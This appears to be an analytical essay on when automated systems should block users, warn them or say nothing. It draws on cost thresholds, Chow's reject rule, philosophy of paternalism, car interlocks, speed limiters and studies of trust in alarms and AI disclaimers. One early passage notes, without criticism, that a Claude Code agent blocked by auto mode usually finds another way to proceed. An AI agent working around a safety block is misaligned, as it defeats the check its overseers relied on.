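Suppose a harmful use is 100 times as bad as a false stop, so *L* = 100*B*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides rough values for users' behaviour. Paid testers rejected a dangerous command 13.6% of the time (*h* = 0.136), and ordinary users reject 3% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless (*f* = 0.03). With these values, blocking is better than warning once *p* exceeds about 1.1%. If 90% of users heeded warnings about harmful uses, the threshold would be about 8.8%.

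In the table of a million actions, 17% of flags are correct if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. That share is above both thresholds, so blocking costs less with either group of users. If 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, 2% of flags are correct, which is between the thresholds, so the better option depends on the users. Out of 1,000 flagged actions, 20 would be harmful, and blocking them all would cost 980*B*. Warning users who behaved like Anthropic's testers would cost about 1,757*B*, because they would let 17 of the 20 go ahead. Warning users who heeded 90% of warnings about harmful uses would cost about 229*B*.

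A system can also say nothing. Silence is cheaper than a warning when the harm a warning would prevent, *phL*, is less than the benefit it would scare people away from, (1 − *p*)*fB*. With the same costs and the same *f*, the three responses divide up the values of *p* like this:

| Users who heed a warning about a harmful use | Silence is cheapest | A warning is cheapest | A block is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
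| 13.6% | below 0.22% | 0.22% to 1.1% | above 1.1% |
| 50% | below 0.06% | 0.06% to 1.9% | above 1.9% |
| 90% | below 0.03% | 0.03% to 8.8% | above 8.8% |

Warnings are the best choice in only a narrow range of cases when people mostly ignore them, but in a much wider range when people heed them. Improving a warning therefore weakens the case for a block.

A maker can also reduce *B*. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false stop typically leads to one retry. If that made a harmful use 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the thresholds for blocking would fall to about 0.11% and 0.96%. *B* is far larger on a hospital ward, because a false stop there can delay urgent treatment.

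NHTSA puts the cost of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes at about $165 billion for 2023, or roughly $1,300 per impaired trip. By the inequality, if a detector were 99.9% accurate, blocking would be cheaper than doing nothing as long as the average false stop cost less than about $730. If a warning alone turned back half of the drunk drivers and none of the sober ones, blocking would be cheaper than warning as long as the average false stop cost less than about $360. Many sober people would lose less than that by waiting or calling a taxi, though someone driving to a hospital might lose much more. At 99% accuracy, blocking would be cheaper than doing nothing only if the average false stop cost less than about $70. NHTSA knows of no technology that comes anywhere close to 99.9%, so accuracy is the main obstacle for now.

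### Chow's rule

The block-or-warn inequality is related to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1957 for programs that sort inputs into categories. Chow allowed the program to decline to answer, for a fixed penalty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to answer only when confidence is above a threshold set by the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for declining, the program should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives how the error rate changes with how often the program declines.

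Chow's program has no user who might heed a warning, so *h* and *f* are zero, and a system should block when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*B*. With *L* = 100*B*, the threshold for *p* is 0.99%. The warning that 13.6% of testers heeded raised it only to 1.1%, so such a warning barely affects this decision.

*Removable Defects* argues from Chow's rule that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", so it should fall as the stakes rise, and a system whose threshold nobody can adjust is badly built. An agent deleting files in a scratch folder and one deleting rows from a company's live database could use the same detector, but the threshold should be lower for the database.

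"Learning to defer", in which a system learns when to hand a decision to an expert, is closer to warning. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) connects it mathematically to Chow's rule. A warning also hands over the decision, but to whoever is using the system. The values of *h* and *f* measure how well that person makes the decision.

All these rules depend on an accurate *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. A detector can correctly rank riskier cases higher and still give misleading probabilities. Llama did something like this when it predicted its refusals. A maker can check *p* by having people review a sample of flags. Based on reviewers' judgements at the University of North Carolina's hospital, *p* was about 38% for the blocked orders they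 reviewed.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality treats each flag as a separate event, but habituation and false alarms lower *h* over time. In the example, a fall in *h* from 90% to 50% would lower the threshold for blocking from 8.8% to 1.9%. A maker who measures *h* in the first week may therefore choose to warn, even though blocking would be the better option by the tenth week.

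Nesse (2018) argues in *The smoke detector principle* that when responding does little harm and missing a danger does great harm, the best system will raise many false alarms. His main examples are bodily defences such as pain, vomiting and fever-like inflammation, which work whether or not the person believes in the danger, whereas a warning depends on the person believing it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. A threshold that suits a block can therefore be too sensitive for a warning.

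The timing of a warning involves a similar compromise. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier collision warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the hazard may disappear by itself. The changes the NTSB wants in Ford's camera also risk unnecessary warnings, since a system that counts short glances will also alert some drivers who were checking a mirror or a road sign.

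The inequality assumes that a block prevents every harmful use, but people find ways around blocks, as some of the North Carolina clinicians did. If users get around a block in more than 10% of harmful cases, a warning that 90% of users heed prevents more harm than the block does.

The inequality also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. When a drone pilot ignores a warning, most of *B* goes to the pilot, while *L* may fall on the crew of another aircraft. The pilot may care less about the crew's loss than about the flight, so a warning can be less effective when other people are at risk. *B* also includes only the benefit lost to a false stop. An adult taking a risk that endangers nobody else may object to being overruled, even when the block takes away almost no benefit and the maker's estimate of the danger is correct.

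## Autonomy: when blocking a user's choice is justified

A user who objects when an accurate system overrules them, even at almost no cost, is appealing to autonomy, a person's right to run their own life. DJI relied partly on this idea when it said that the operator, whom regulators hold responsible for a flight, should have the final decision. AI companies write a version of it into the rules for their models. As an argument for warning only, it goes like this:

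1. Competent adults may run risks to themselves.
2. A warning gives them what they need to decide whether to run a risk.
3. A block takes that decision away from them.
4. Systems should therefore warn users and not block them.

The argument is against paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interference with a person, against their will, on the grounds that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. Companies can be paternalistic as well as states, though some philosophers worry only about the state. A company that builds a limit into a product may even control its users more tightly than a law would, since people can break a law.

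### Who bears the risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. Philosophers now call this the harm principle. Under this principle, if people endanger only themselves, others may argue and plead with them but may not compel them.

The principle of autonomy protects fewer users than it seems to, because some users' choices endanger other people. The drone pilot in Santa Monica endangered two people in a water bomber. A doctor who overrides a drug alert puts a patient at risk, and an airline captain's choices can endanger a cabin full of passengers. None of them has a right to risk someone else's life. Their skill and information may be good reasons to let them decide, but evidence that they decide badly can outweigh those reasons.

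Supporters of a limit can try to stretch the principle, because almost any injury also harms somebody else in some way. The philosophers Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist examine this argument in *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*. When a drunk driver crashes alone, the public may pay for the hospital care, but society chose to offer that care and could in principle bill the driver. They conclude that whether such costs justify a limit without paternalism depends on whether one takes a welfare state for granted. A designer who weighs blocking against warning faces the same problem, because the harm from a harmful use can include harm to the user. An opponent of paternalism would leave out harm to the user whenever the user knows the danger and accepts it.

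Even where other people were at risk, Mill preferred warning buyers of poison and recording their purchases to letting a third party block sales. He observed that poisons also have useful purposes, so restricting murderers' access would restrict everyone else's too. He favoured a label stating the danger, since no buyer would want to be unaware of it, and a register in which the seller recorded who had bought the poison and why. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because that would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses.

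### Whether the user knows enough to choose

Mill thought that an official may seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge and turn them back if there is no time to warn them. He wrote that this does not really infringe the person's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the person does not want to fall into the water. When the bridge is merely risky, only the person crossing can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others should only warn them. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

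Those exceptions matter for automated systems. The Ford driver in San Antonio was arguably too absorbed in his screen to weigh the risk, even after an alert shortly before the crash.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's exceptions into a general rule, which Arneson quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980). The state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when it has to intervene temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. This is soft paternalism. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop even people who know the danger and have freely accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a version of Mill's bridge example in which the person crossing speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold the person back long enough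 to learn whether they know about the danger, but would have to let them cross if they know and still want to.

Software can follow this procedure by stopping an action, explaining the danger and then letting the user go ahead. But it also has to find out whether the user has understood, and a click on "Confirm" is poor evidence of that. In the browser experiment by Felt and colleagues, people who read the redesigned warning identified the threat about as often as they would have by guessing. A question that only an informed person could answer would be a better check, though users who saw it every week would soon learn the answer and stop thinking about the danger.

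The redesigned warning also made far more people turn back, which raises doubt about whether the choice was theirs. Smids (2012), in *The Voluntariness of Persuasive Technology*, calls a technology manipulative if it influences users in ways they are unaware of and can't control. A bright button for the safe option and a half-hidden link for the other come close to that. Defenders would call the design a nudge, a way of presenting choices that steers people towards their own goals without forbidding anything, since users could still find the link. Someone who cares about autonomy might still prefer a block that users can recognize as one.

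Other philosophers think soft paternalism permits too little. Arneson writes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg stated the best available arguments against hard paternalism and that they fail. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that opponents of hard paternalism would sometimes have to let people kill themselves unintentionally. A person who knowingly accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of death doesn't want to be the one who dies. Mill could answer that the person thought the risk worth taking. That answer is convincing for a climber who has considered the route, but much less so for a user who has dismissed a pop-up warning.

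### Blocking an action or declining to help

A block takes away a decision only if the user was entitled to make it. Locking up a neighbour's ladder restricts their freedom in a way that refusing to lend them yours does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, failing to do something can be paternalistic, but only if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, which the entry calls the trickiest condition to capture. In one of its examples, a father who distrusts one child's judgement about money leaves the inheritance to another child, to use in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty.

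A limit on a device is easier to justify when the user doesn't own it. *Need for speed?* (Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen) mentions that electric scooters for hire in many cities often can't go faster than about 20 km/h. The company owns the scooter, and a customer in a hurry can take a taxi, so the company has only declined to provide a faster ride. A drone owner has a stronger complaint about a geofence, because it restricts what they can do with their own property. The complaint is weaker if the owner knew about the geofence and could have bought another make, and stronger if the maker added it in an update after the sale.

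Whether a block is justified also depends on what else the user can do. If a navigation app won't plan a route down a closed road, the driver can still take that road, but not if the car itself won't enter it. Declining to help can restrict people as much as force does when nobody else can help. If the only pharmacist in a remote town won't supply a drug, the pharmacist has in effect decided that the patient goes without it. The captain who landed on the Hudson could not switch to another aircraft when the software weakened his last pulls on the stick. Similarly, if a law makes every manufacturer fit the same limit, buyers can no longer choose a product without it.

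The objection to blocking is strong when users own the device and have no other way to do what they want, but it nearly disappears when they are renting the tool and can easily find another. Makers also have some freedom, because Mill's principle limits what people may force on one another and doesn't oblige anyone to help with a plan they think is dangerous.

### When people defeat their own goals

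In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly doubts that people choose badly because they lack information. She begins with Americans who eat too much, borrow too much and save too little. She writes that the usual remedies are to tell them things they mostly know already and to urge more willpower. Drawing on psychology, she argues that people are "intractably irrational" (quoted in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*) and that care and introspection won't fix this. She concludes that the state may sometimes force people to do what serves their own goals.

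Denbow's 2014 review, *Against autonomy*, explains that Conly defends coercing people about the means to their goals, but not about the goals themselves. On that view, a government could require seat belts for people who care more about safety than convenience, but it would not have the same reason to require a helmet for a motorcyclist who cares more about feeling the wind in his hair. *Justifying Paternalism*, a First Things summary of Cass Sunstein's review of Conly's book, adds that the benefits of each measure must outweigh its drawbacks.

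Conly's account fits the drivers who nudged the wheel with a knee to silence Autopilot, since presumably none of them wanted to crash. But her argument requires a judgment better than the user's, and software often doesn't provide one. In the Harvard practices, reviewers agreed with about two-thirds of doctors' overrides of drug alerts. The argument also requires knowledge of what users want. A limit in a mass-market product applies to millions of people with different goals, and its designer can't ask each of them.

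*Against Paternalism*, a reply on Libertarianism.org, objects that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as their welfare. Conly thinks autonomy deserves less weight because people choose so badly by their own standards. They disagree about whether choosing for oneself has value even when one chooses badly. Mill thought it did, and wrote that a person's way of arranging their life is best because it is their own. Mill's argument is a good reason to let people choose a dangerous sport, but a weak defence of driving without a seat belt because one forgot to put it on.

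### Rule by design

Conly writes about what the state may force people to do, while the legal scholar Roger Brownsword writes about how it does so. In *Law, Technology and Society*, he uses the term "technological management" for designing products, processes and places so that people can't do things that a rule might otherwise have forbidden. For example, a car that can't exceed the speed limit removes the driver's choice of whether to obey it.

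Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, contrasts control by technology with a community whose citizens do the right thing for the right reasons. If speeding is impossible, drivers can't show consideration by choosing to drive slowly past a school. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, likewise concludes that moving from law to technological management reduces human agency.

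Enforcing a limit can also stop people from breaking a rule when breaking it is right, as when a driver speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital. A court can excuse that driver afterwards, but an engine that cuts its power at the speed limit prevents the driver from speeding at all. In *Resistance is futile*, a philosopher of technology interviewed by Braun (2016) compares a traffic sign, which drivers choose to obey, with a speed bump, and says that with such designs "disobedience becomes impossible". The speed bump is a poor example, though, because an ambulance can drive over one quickly if the crew accept the jolt. That makes it a soft limit, and this objection applies mainly to hard ones.

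Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that a driver who can't speed still makes plenty of moral choices, such as whether to tailgate or pay attention. They add that if bad options were worth preserving for the sake of moral choice, engineers should redesign cars to break through the barriers that protect pedestrians. This is a good answer to the worry about virtue, but not to the worry about emergencies, where the option to speed has value because speeding is sometimes right. An override would address that worry, particularly if the system recorded each use so that the driver had to justify it later.

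They dismiss as speculative the further fear that one such device would start a slide towards totalitarian control. States have long shaped products to prevent harm without that result. But Brownsword most fears the combined effect of replacing a great many rules with physical limits, which no single device could show.

### The seat-belt interlock

An early example of a hard limit is the seat-belt interlock, which the US regulator NHTSA required in all cars of the 1974 model year from August 1973. It prevented the car from starting unless the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that supporters hoped to defeat the common practices of fastening the belt behind the seat or knotting it, which people had used to silence earlier reminders.

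Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor who co-wrote a history of car safety regulation, says Congress got more letters complaining about it than about Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. In October 1974 Congress passed a law that stopped NHTSA from requiring interlocks. President Ford signed it, noting in his signing statement that more than 56,000 people had died on American highways the year before. Federal law still bars safety standards from requiring interlocks, though carmakers may choose to fit them.

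An unbelted driver mainly endangers himself, so Mill's principle applied well to the seat-belt interlock, which kept a car from starting until belts were fastened. Some philosophers would defend the interlock by appealing to hypothetical consent. They argue that people know they undervalue future benefits, so they would reasonably agree to let someone make them wear belts. Many drivers plainly did not agree. Those who wrote to Congress may not have been typical, but a maker who relies on the consent users would give if they were more reasonable can still end up with no limit at all.

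Congress also barred any required buzzer from sounding for more than eight seconds, a restriction it removed from the same section in 2012. Users can evidently resent a warning they can't silence almost as much as a block.

### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock keeps a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. The Swedish government announced that all new cars would have one by 2012, but its successor withdrew the commitment. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist defend requiring interlocks in all new cars. Drunk drivers endanger other people, which satisfies the harm principle. Alcohol also impairs the decision to drive, so at some level of drunkenness a soft paternalist could justify stopping the driver even on an empty road. About half of the drivers who die after drinking are alcoholics, who may not have chosen freely to drink either.

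They also compare the interlock with the methods it would replace. A single police breath test at the roadside is more intrusive than a single test in one's own car, and prison is far worse. They reject the complaint that interlocks would take responsibility away from drivers. They argue that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided, so giving engineers a duty to prevent drunk driving doesn't make a drunk driver less to blame.

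The interlock compares less favourably with policing when one counts everyone it affects. Police test some drivers occasionally, while a universal interlock tests every sober driver on every trip. A Swedish commission estimated that universal interlocks would cost 14 billion kronor a year, about a third of it for inconvenience such as waiting for the device to warm up. It estimated the harm from drunk driving at 1.5 billion kronor in material costs and 5.5 billion in human costs. On those figures, interlocks would have cost twice as much as they saved even if they prevented every drunk-driving crash. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist accepted that the device was then too expensive to require in all cars, but expected better technology to change that.

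Restricting interlocks to convicted drunk drivers avoids most of the cost. It also changes the moral argument, because these drivers have already shown that they will endanger others, so a test in their cars is more likely to stop someone who is really drunk. The device keeps them from driving drunk while it is fitted, but several studies found that they tended to start again after its removal. This partly supports Brownsword, since the interlock had controlled their behaviour without changing what they wanted to do.

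Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist would also allow an override for emergencies, if the car recorded and reported its use and drivers who abused it faced prosecution. Mill's poison register similarly let buyers go ahead but kept a record of the purchase.

The public may also accept alcohol limits more readily than seat-belt limits. In Sweden, 90% of people wanted harsher punishments for drunk driving, although people who support punishing offenders may not agree to a breath test every morning. The US Congress, which had got rid of the seat-belt interlock, in 2021 ordered a rule on detecting impaired drivers. The danger that drunk driving poses to other people probably explains much of the difference.

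### Speed limiters

Intelligent speed assistance uses maps or a camera to find the speed limit. Advisory versions warn the driver, while limiting versions restrict engine power so that the car can't go faster. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen cite studies in which limiting versions were three to ten times as effective as advisory ones at reducing accidents. They want almost all cars to have a limiter, with exceptions for emergency vehicles. Their argument is that the state should change the design of a product when four conditions hold:

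- The change would greatly reduce the harm that users do to others through illegal use, without causing comparable harm.
- That use ought to be illegal.
- The change would leave every significant lawful use possible.
- No other feasible method would be more efficient.

These conditions are also a useful test for other hard limits. DJI's old geofences failed the test because they stopped lawful flights by pilots who had FAA approval. The hospital alert that nearly blocked warfarin orders failed because prescribing the two drugs together was legal and sometimes right.

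A speed limiter does better, as long as it has the correct limit. The map in the Ford that crashed in Philadelphia had an outdated limit for the work zone, and a limiter that mistook a 70 mph highway for a 30 mph street could cause a crash. Critics also worry that a limiter could stop drivers from accelerating while they overtake. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen answer that drivers in simulators adapted by overtaking less. They credit Smids with an earlier and more direct argument for compulsory speed assistance, based on the number of people that speeding injures and kills. Smids accepted that a limiter might add some risk for the driver, but thought drivers should bear it to make others safer.

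The European Union chose a milder design for everyone. European law has required speed assistance in all new vehicles sold since July 2024 (Reagan and Cicchino, 2025, *ISA in the USA?*), but drivers can override it. Davis (2024), in a briefing for Scottish policy makers, *Acceptance of Intelligent Speed Adaptation to UK vehicles*, reports that researchers think public acceptance and voluntary systems that drivers can override are important before any such requirement. If the studies of limiting systems are right, the EU gave up a good deal of safety for public acceptance.

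American states have instead imposed stricter limits on far fewer people. Families for Safe Streets' *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026) counts nine jurisdictions with laws requiring limiters for dangerous repeat speeders, up from three before the 2026 legislative session. Since 1 July 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order a limiter for people convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph, according to AutoGuide's *Virginia's New Law Can Put Speed Limiting Devices In Your Personal Car*. Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”* reports that a driver caught speeding 16 times in 12 months in New York City must have one for at least a year. California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024 that would have put speed assistance in every new car, and legislators then took up one aimed at the worst speeders, according to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating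 Speed-Limiting Devices*.

Mill would probably have approved of singling out offenders. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that someone convicted of violence while drunk could properly face a legal restriction that applied only to them. A record of serious speeding shows that rules and fines have already failed with a driver. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026) describes that state's law as a tool for drivers whose behaviour repeated enforcement has not reliably changed.

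Offenders may also agree to a limiter, if only because the alternative is worse. Under Virginia's law, the state offers some repeat offenders the device instead of a suspended licence or jail, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers’ Cars* (2025). Consent under that pressure carries little weight, but a limiter leaves the driver more freedom than a suspension would. It may also protect the public better than a suspension. Fortune reported that the sponsor of Washington's law cited studies showing that about three-quarters of people who lose their licences drive anyway.

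When Washington's programme begins in January 2029, drivers will be able to override the limiter three times a month, according to Land Line. This allows some justified disobedience, which a hard limit would prevent. But the three overrides have to cover emergencies too, so a driver who has used them all to get to work on time will have none left that month for a trip to the hospital.

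## Trust: how warnings and blocks change reliance on a system

People use a system's limits and warnings to judge how much they can rely on it. A pilot whose drone will not take off near a runway may stop checking the official map, and a driver who gets many false collision alerts may stop braking for them. The choice between blocking and warning therefore also affects what people do in situations that neither covers.

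### Trust, reliance and calibration

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be let down. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the steering to the car. People often rely on systems they trust, but a pilot may trust an autopilot and still not have time to switch it on.

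Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on it about as much as its reliability justifies. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system too much. It malfunctioned, and they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators trusted automated controllers too little, rejected them, and lost much of the benefit.

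A user's average level of trust can be right while their trust in particular functions is wrong. A BlueCruise driver may reasonably trust the car to stay in its lane, but it would be dangerous to trust it equally to stop for a stationary vehicle at 70 mph. Lee and See call the ability to make such distinctions functional specificity. A related quality, resolution, is how closely trust follows changes in a system's capability. Users of any system with an operating envelope need both, because their trust should fall when they reach the edge of that envelope.

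### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An alarm system gives people information both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and not acting when there is no alarm "reliance", a narrower use of the word than the one above.

In theory, these two responses should depend on different errors. False alarms make each alarm less likely to be right, so they should make people less willing to act on one. Missed cases make the absence of an alarm a less reliable sign of safety, so people should check more for themselves. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, only 17% of the flags in Claude Code's auto mode would be correct, but about 99.98% of the actions it let through would be harmless. A user would have good reason to doubt a flag and little reason to inspect the unflagged actions, although 99.9% of all actions would be harmless even without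 a detector.

People don't keep compliance and reliance entirely separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching for a gauge to leave its safe range. One group had no alarm on the gauge, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

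The students whose alarm missed failures acted every time it sounded. They also watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed. The students with false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge when the alarm was silent, since it never missed a failure. Yet they followed the target significantly worse during those periods than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. They were also worse at telling real failures from normal readings than the students whose alarm missed most failures. False alarms had weakened both the students' response to the alarm and their reliance on its silence, while missed failures had mainly weakened their reliance on silence. The groups were small, and the researchers had told the students which kind of error to expect.

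Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar asymmetry when both kinds of error could occur. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red signal for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". In two of the groups, 90% of the green signals were correct. The group whose red signals were 95% correct used the green ones to judge that an image was safe, but the group whose red signals were only 75% correct ignored the green ones. Too many false alarms can therefore lead people to disregard a system even when it correctly indicates that there is no threat.

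The effect is less consistent in driving. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers obeyed collision warnings at similar rates even though the false alarm rates differed. Too little trust can also be a bigger problem than too much. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies of alarm systems find that people use them too little and often do worse than the alarm would have done alone. The students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study would have scored better by following the signals without looking at the images.

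### False assurance from enforced limits

Opponents of enforced limits argue that these limits create false assurance, because users infer that whatever the system allows is safe. The inference is partly sound, since a limit that stops some dangerous uses makes the remaining ones safer on average, and users can reasonably check less. The harm comes when users reduce their checking by more than the limit justifies.

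Suppose careful users avoid 60% of harmful uses by themselves, so 40% go ahead. The maker then adds a block that stops half of all harmful uses, including half of those that users would have missed. If users stay as careful as before, only 20% go ahead. If they relax so much that they avoid only 10% of what the block misses, 45% go ahead, which is more than without the block. A block that stopped 90% would still be an improvement even if users gave up checking entirely, because only 10% would go ahead. If a block stops at least as large a share of harmful uses as users used to avoid, false assurance can't make things worse than having no block.

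That holds only for the danger the block detects. If users also relax about dangers it doesn't detect, nothing offsets their loss of care. Ford's Blue Zones kept hands-free driving off roads with crossing traffic but didn't address the danger of stationary vehicles at night. A driver who took the availability of hands-free mode as a sign that the car could handle the road would have been wrong about that danger, which killed three people. Nobody has shown that the two Ford drivers reasoned this way, and alcohol and distraction explain a good deal of what they did.

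Indirect evidence suggests it is reasonable to worry that enforced limits make people less vigilant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people were more likely to stop monitoring a system properly when it was highly reliable. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite a study in which certification raised people's trust in AI systems they had not yet used and made people less vigilant. Like an enforced limit, a certificate suggests that someone has already checked for danger, although it doesn't block anything.

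Warnings can create false assurance too. If a system warns only when it detects a problem, users may take the absence of a warning to mean that there is no problem. A notice that appears every time avoids this, but it gives no information about the specific case.

### What owners believe about their cars

The closest evidence on enforced limits comes from surveys of drivers. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) surveyed roughly 600 owners on how they used three systems, all of which require the driver to supervise. General Motors' Super Cruise allows hands-free driving but restricts where drivers can use it. Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist require hands on the wheel.

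| System | Users comfortable letting it drive without watching the road |
|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 53% |
| Autopilot | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

The system with the location limit had the most overconfident users, which fits the false-assurance argument, but the systems and their owners also differed in many other ways. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and marketing probably contributed. Commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. The name Autopilot suggests more than the system can do, whereas the "Assist" in ProPILOT Assist implies that the driver is still in charge. Most owners of Super Cruise and Autopilot were men, while ProPILOT Assist had about as many women as men. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, but a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35.

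The owners had also chosen their cars. People who already wanted a car that drives itself may have bought the one advertised as hands-free. Autopilot had no location limit, yet its figure was 42%, which suggests that the limit was not the main cause. To isolate the effect of the limit, researchers would have to randomly assign drivers to the same car with or without it, then measure both where they looked and what they believed.

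Drivers generally say they want safeguards. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) covers a separate survey of more than 1,000 drivers. A majority said they would be comfortable with each of three kinds of monitoring: sensors on the wheel, a camera on their hands or a camera on their face. More drivers preferred hands-on lane centering than hands-free. Among those who wanted lane centering but did not specifically prefer hands-free, about two-thirds would buy a car with the hands-on version and fewer than half would buy one with the hands-free version. Some drivers who preferred hands-free said it would give them more chance to do other things.

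The owners in the first survey were fairly tolerant of enforcement as well. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had switched off and would not restart, though some had confused a brief suspension with a lockout. Just over half of those who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. Once the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed they would feel safer with them.

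That answer helps a maker who worries that customers will reject a lockout, but it doesn't show that customers would be safer with one. Drivers who feel safer because the car is monitoring them may watch the road less. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with Volvo drivers. In the later part of the trial, they were more likely to take their eyes or hands off driving when the car was steering than when they drove manually.

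### Disclaimers on AI answers

Researchers can measure calibration more directly with AI answers, because they can decide in advance which answers will be wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and then answered again. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

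The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the advice. One was plain, and another ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third highlighted words that the model had generated with low confidence. The last gave the reasoning for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out. The table shows how often participants switched to correct advice and resisted wrong advice on logic questions where their first answer differed from the model's.

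| Version of the advice | Followed correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. People who saw either one also followed correct advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following correct advice and resisting wrong advice. With plain advice, people were 1.17 times as likely to follow correct advice as wrong advice, and with the disclaimer they were 1.62 times as likely.

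This result modestly supports disclaimers. The improvement did not appear in the estimation task, and it was the only significant result among twelve comparisons of that ratio, so it may be due to chance. Participants saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues accept that it might lose its effect with long use, as other repeated warnings do. None of the versions significantly changed how many questions people got right. Across all four versions, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% with advice, but it would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the correct answer when either their own answer or the advice was right.

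Participants were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly. A user who feels sure about when to rely on a model may therefore be no better at deciding when to do so.

A longer explanation of the risks doesn't seem to solve this. Zhou, Tu and colleagues randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", or one of four sets of cards describing the risks of language models with examples. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did, but explaining how the models work made no significant difference. People who had seen the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use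 a model (3.85, compared with 3.97 for those who saw the usual line).

The cards reduced people's preference for AI over ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with a disability, but not for emotional companionship. This difference may reflect better-targeted trust, or people may have been more attached to AI as a companion. The researchers did not test whether people relied on correct answers and rejected wrong ones, so the lower trust could be an improvement or an overcorrection.

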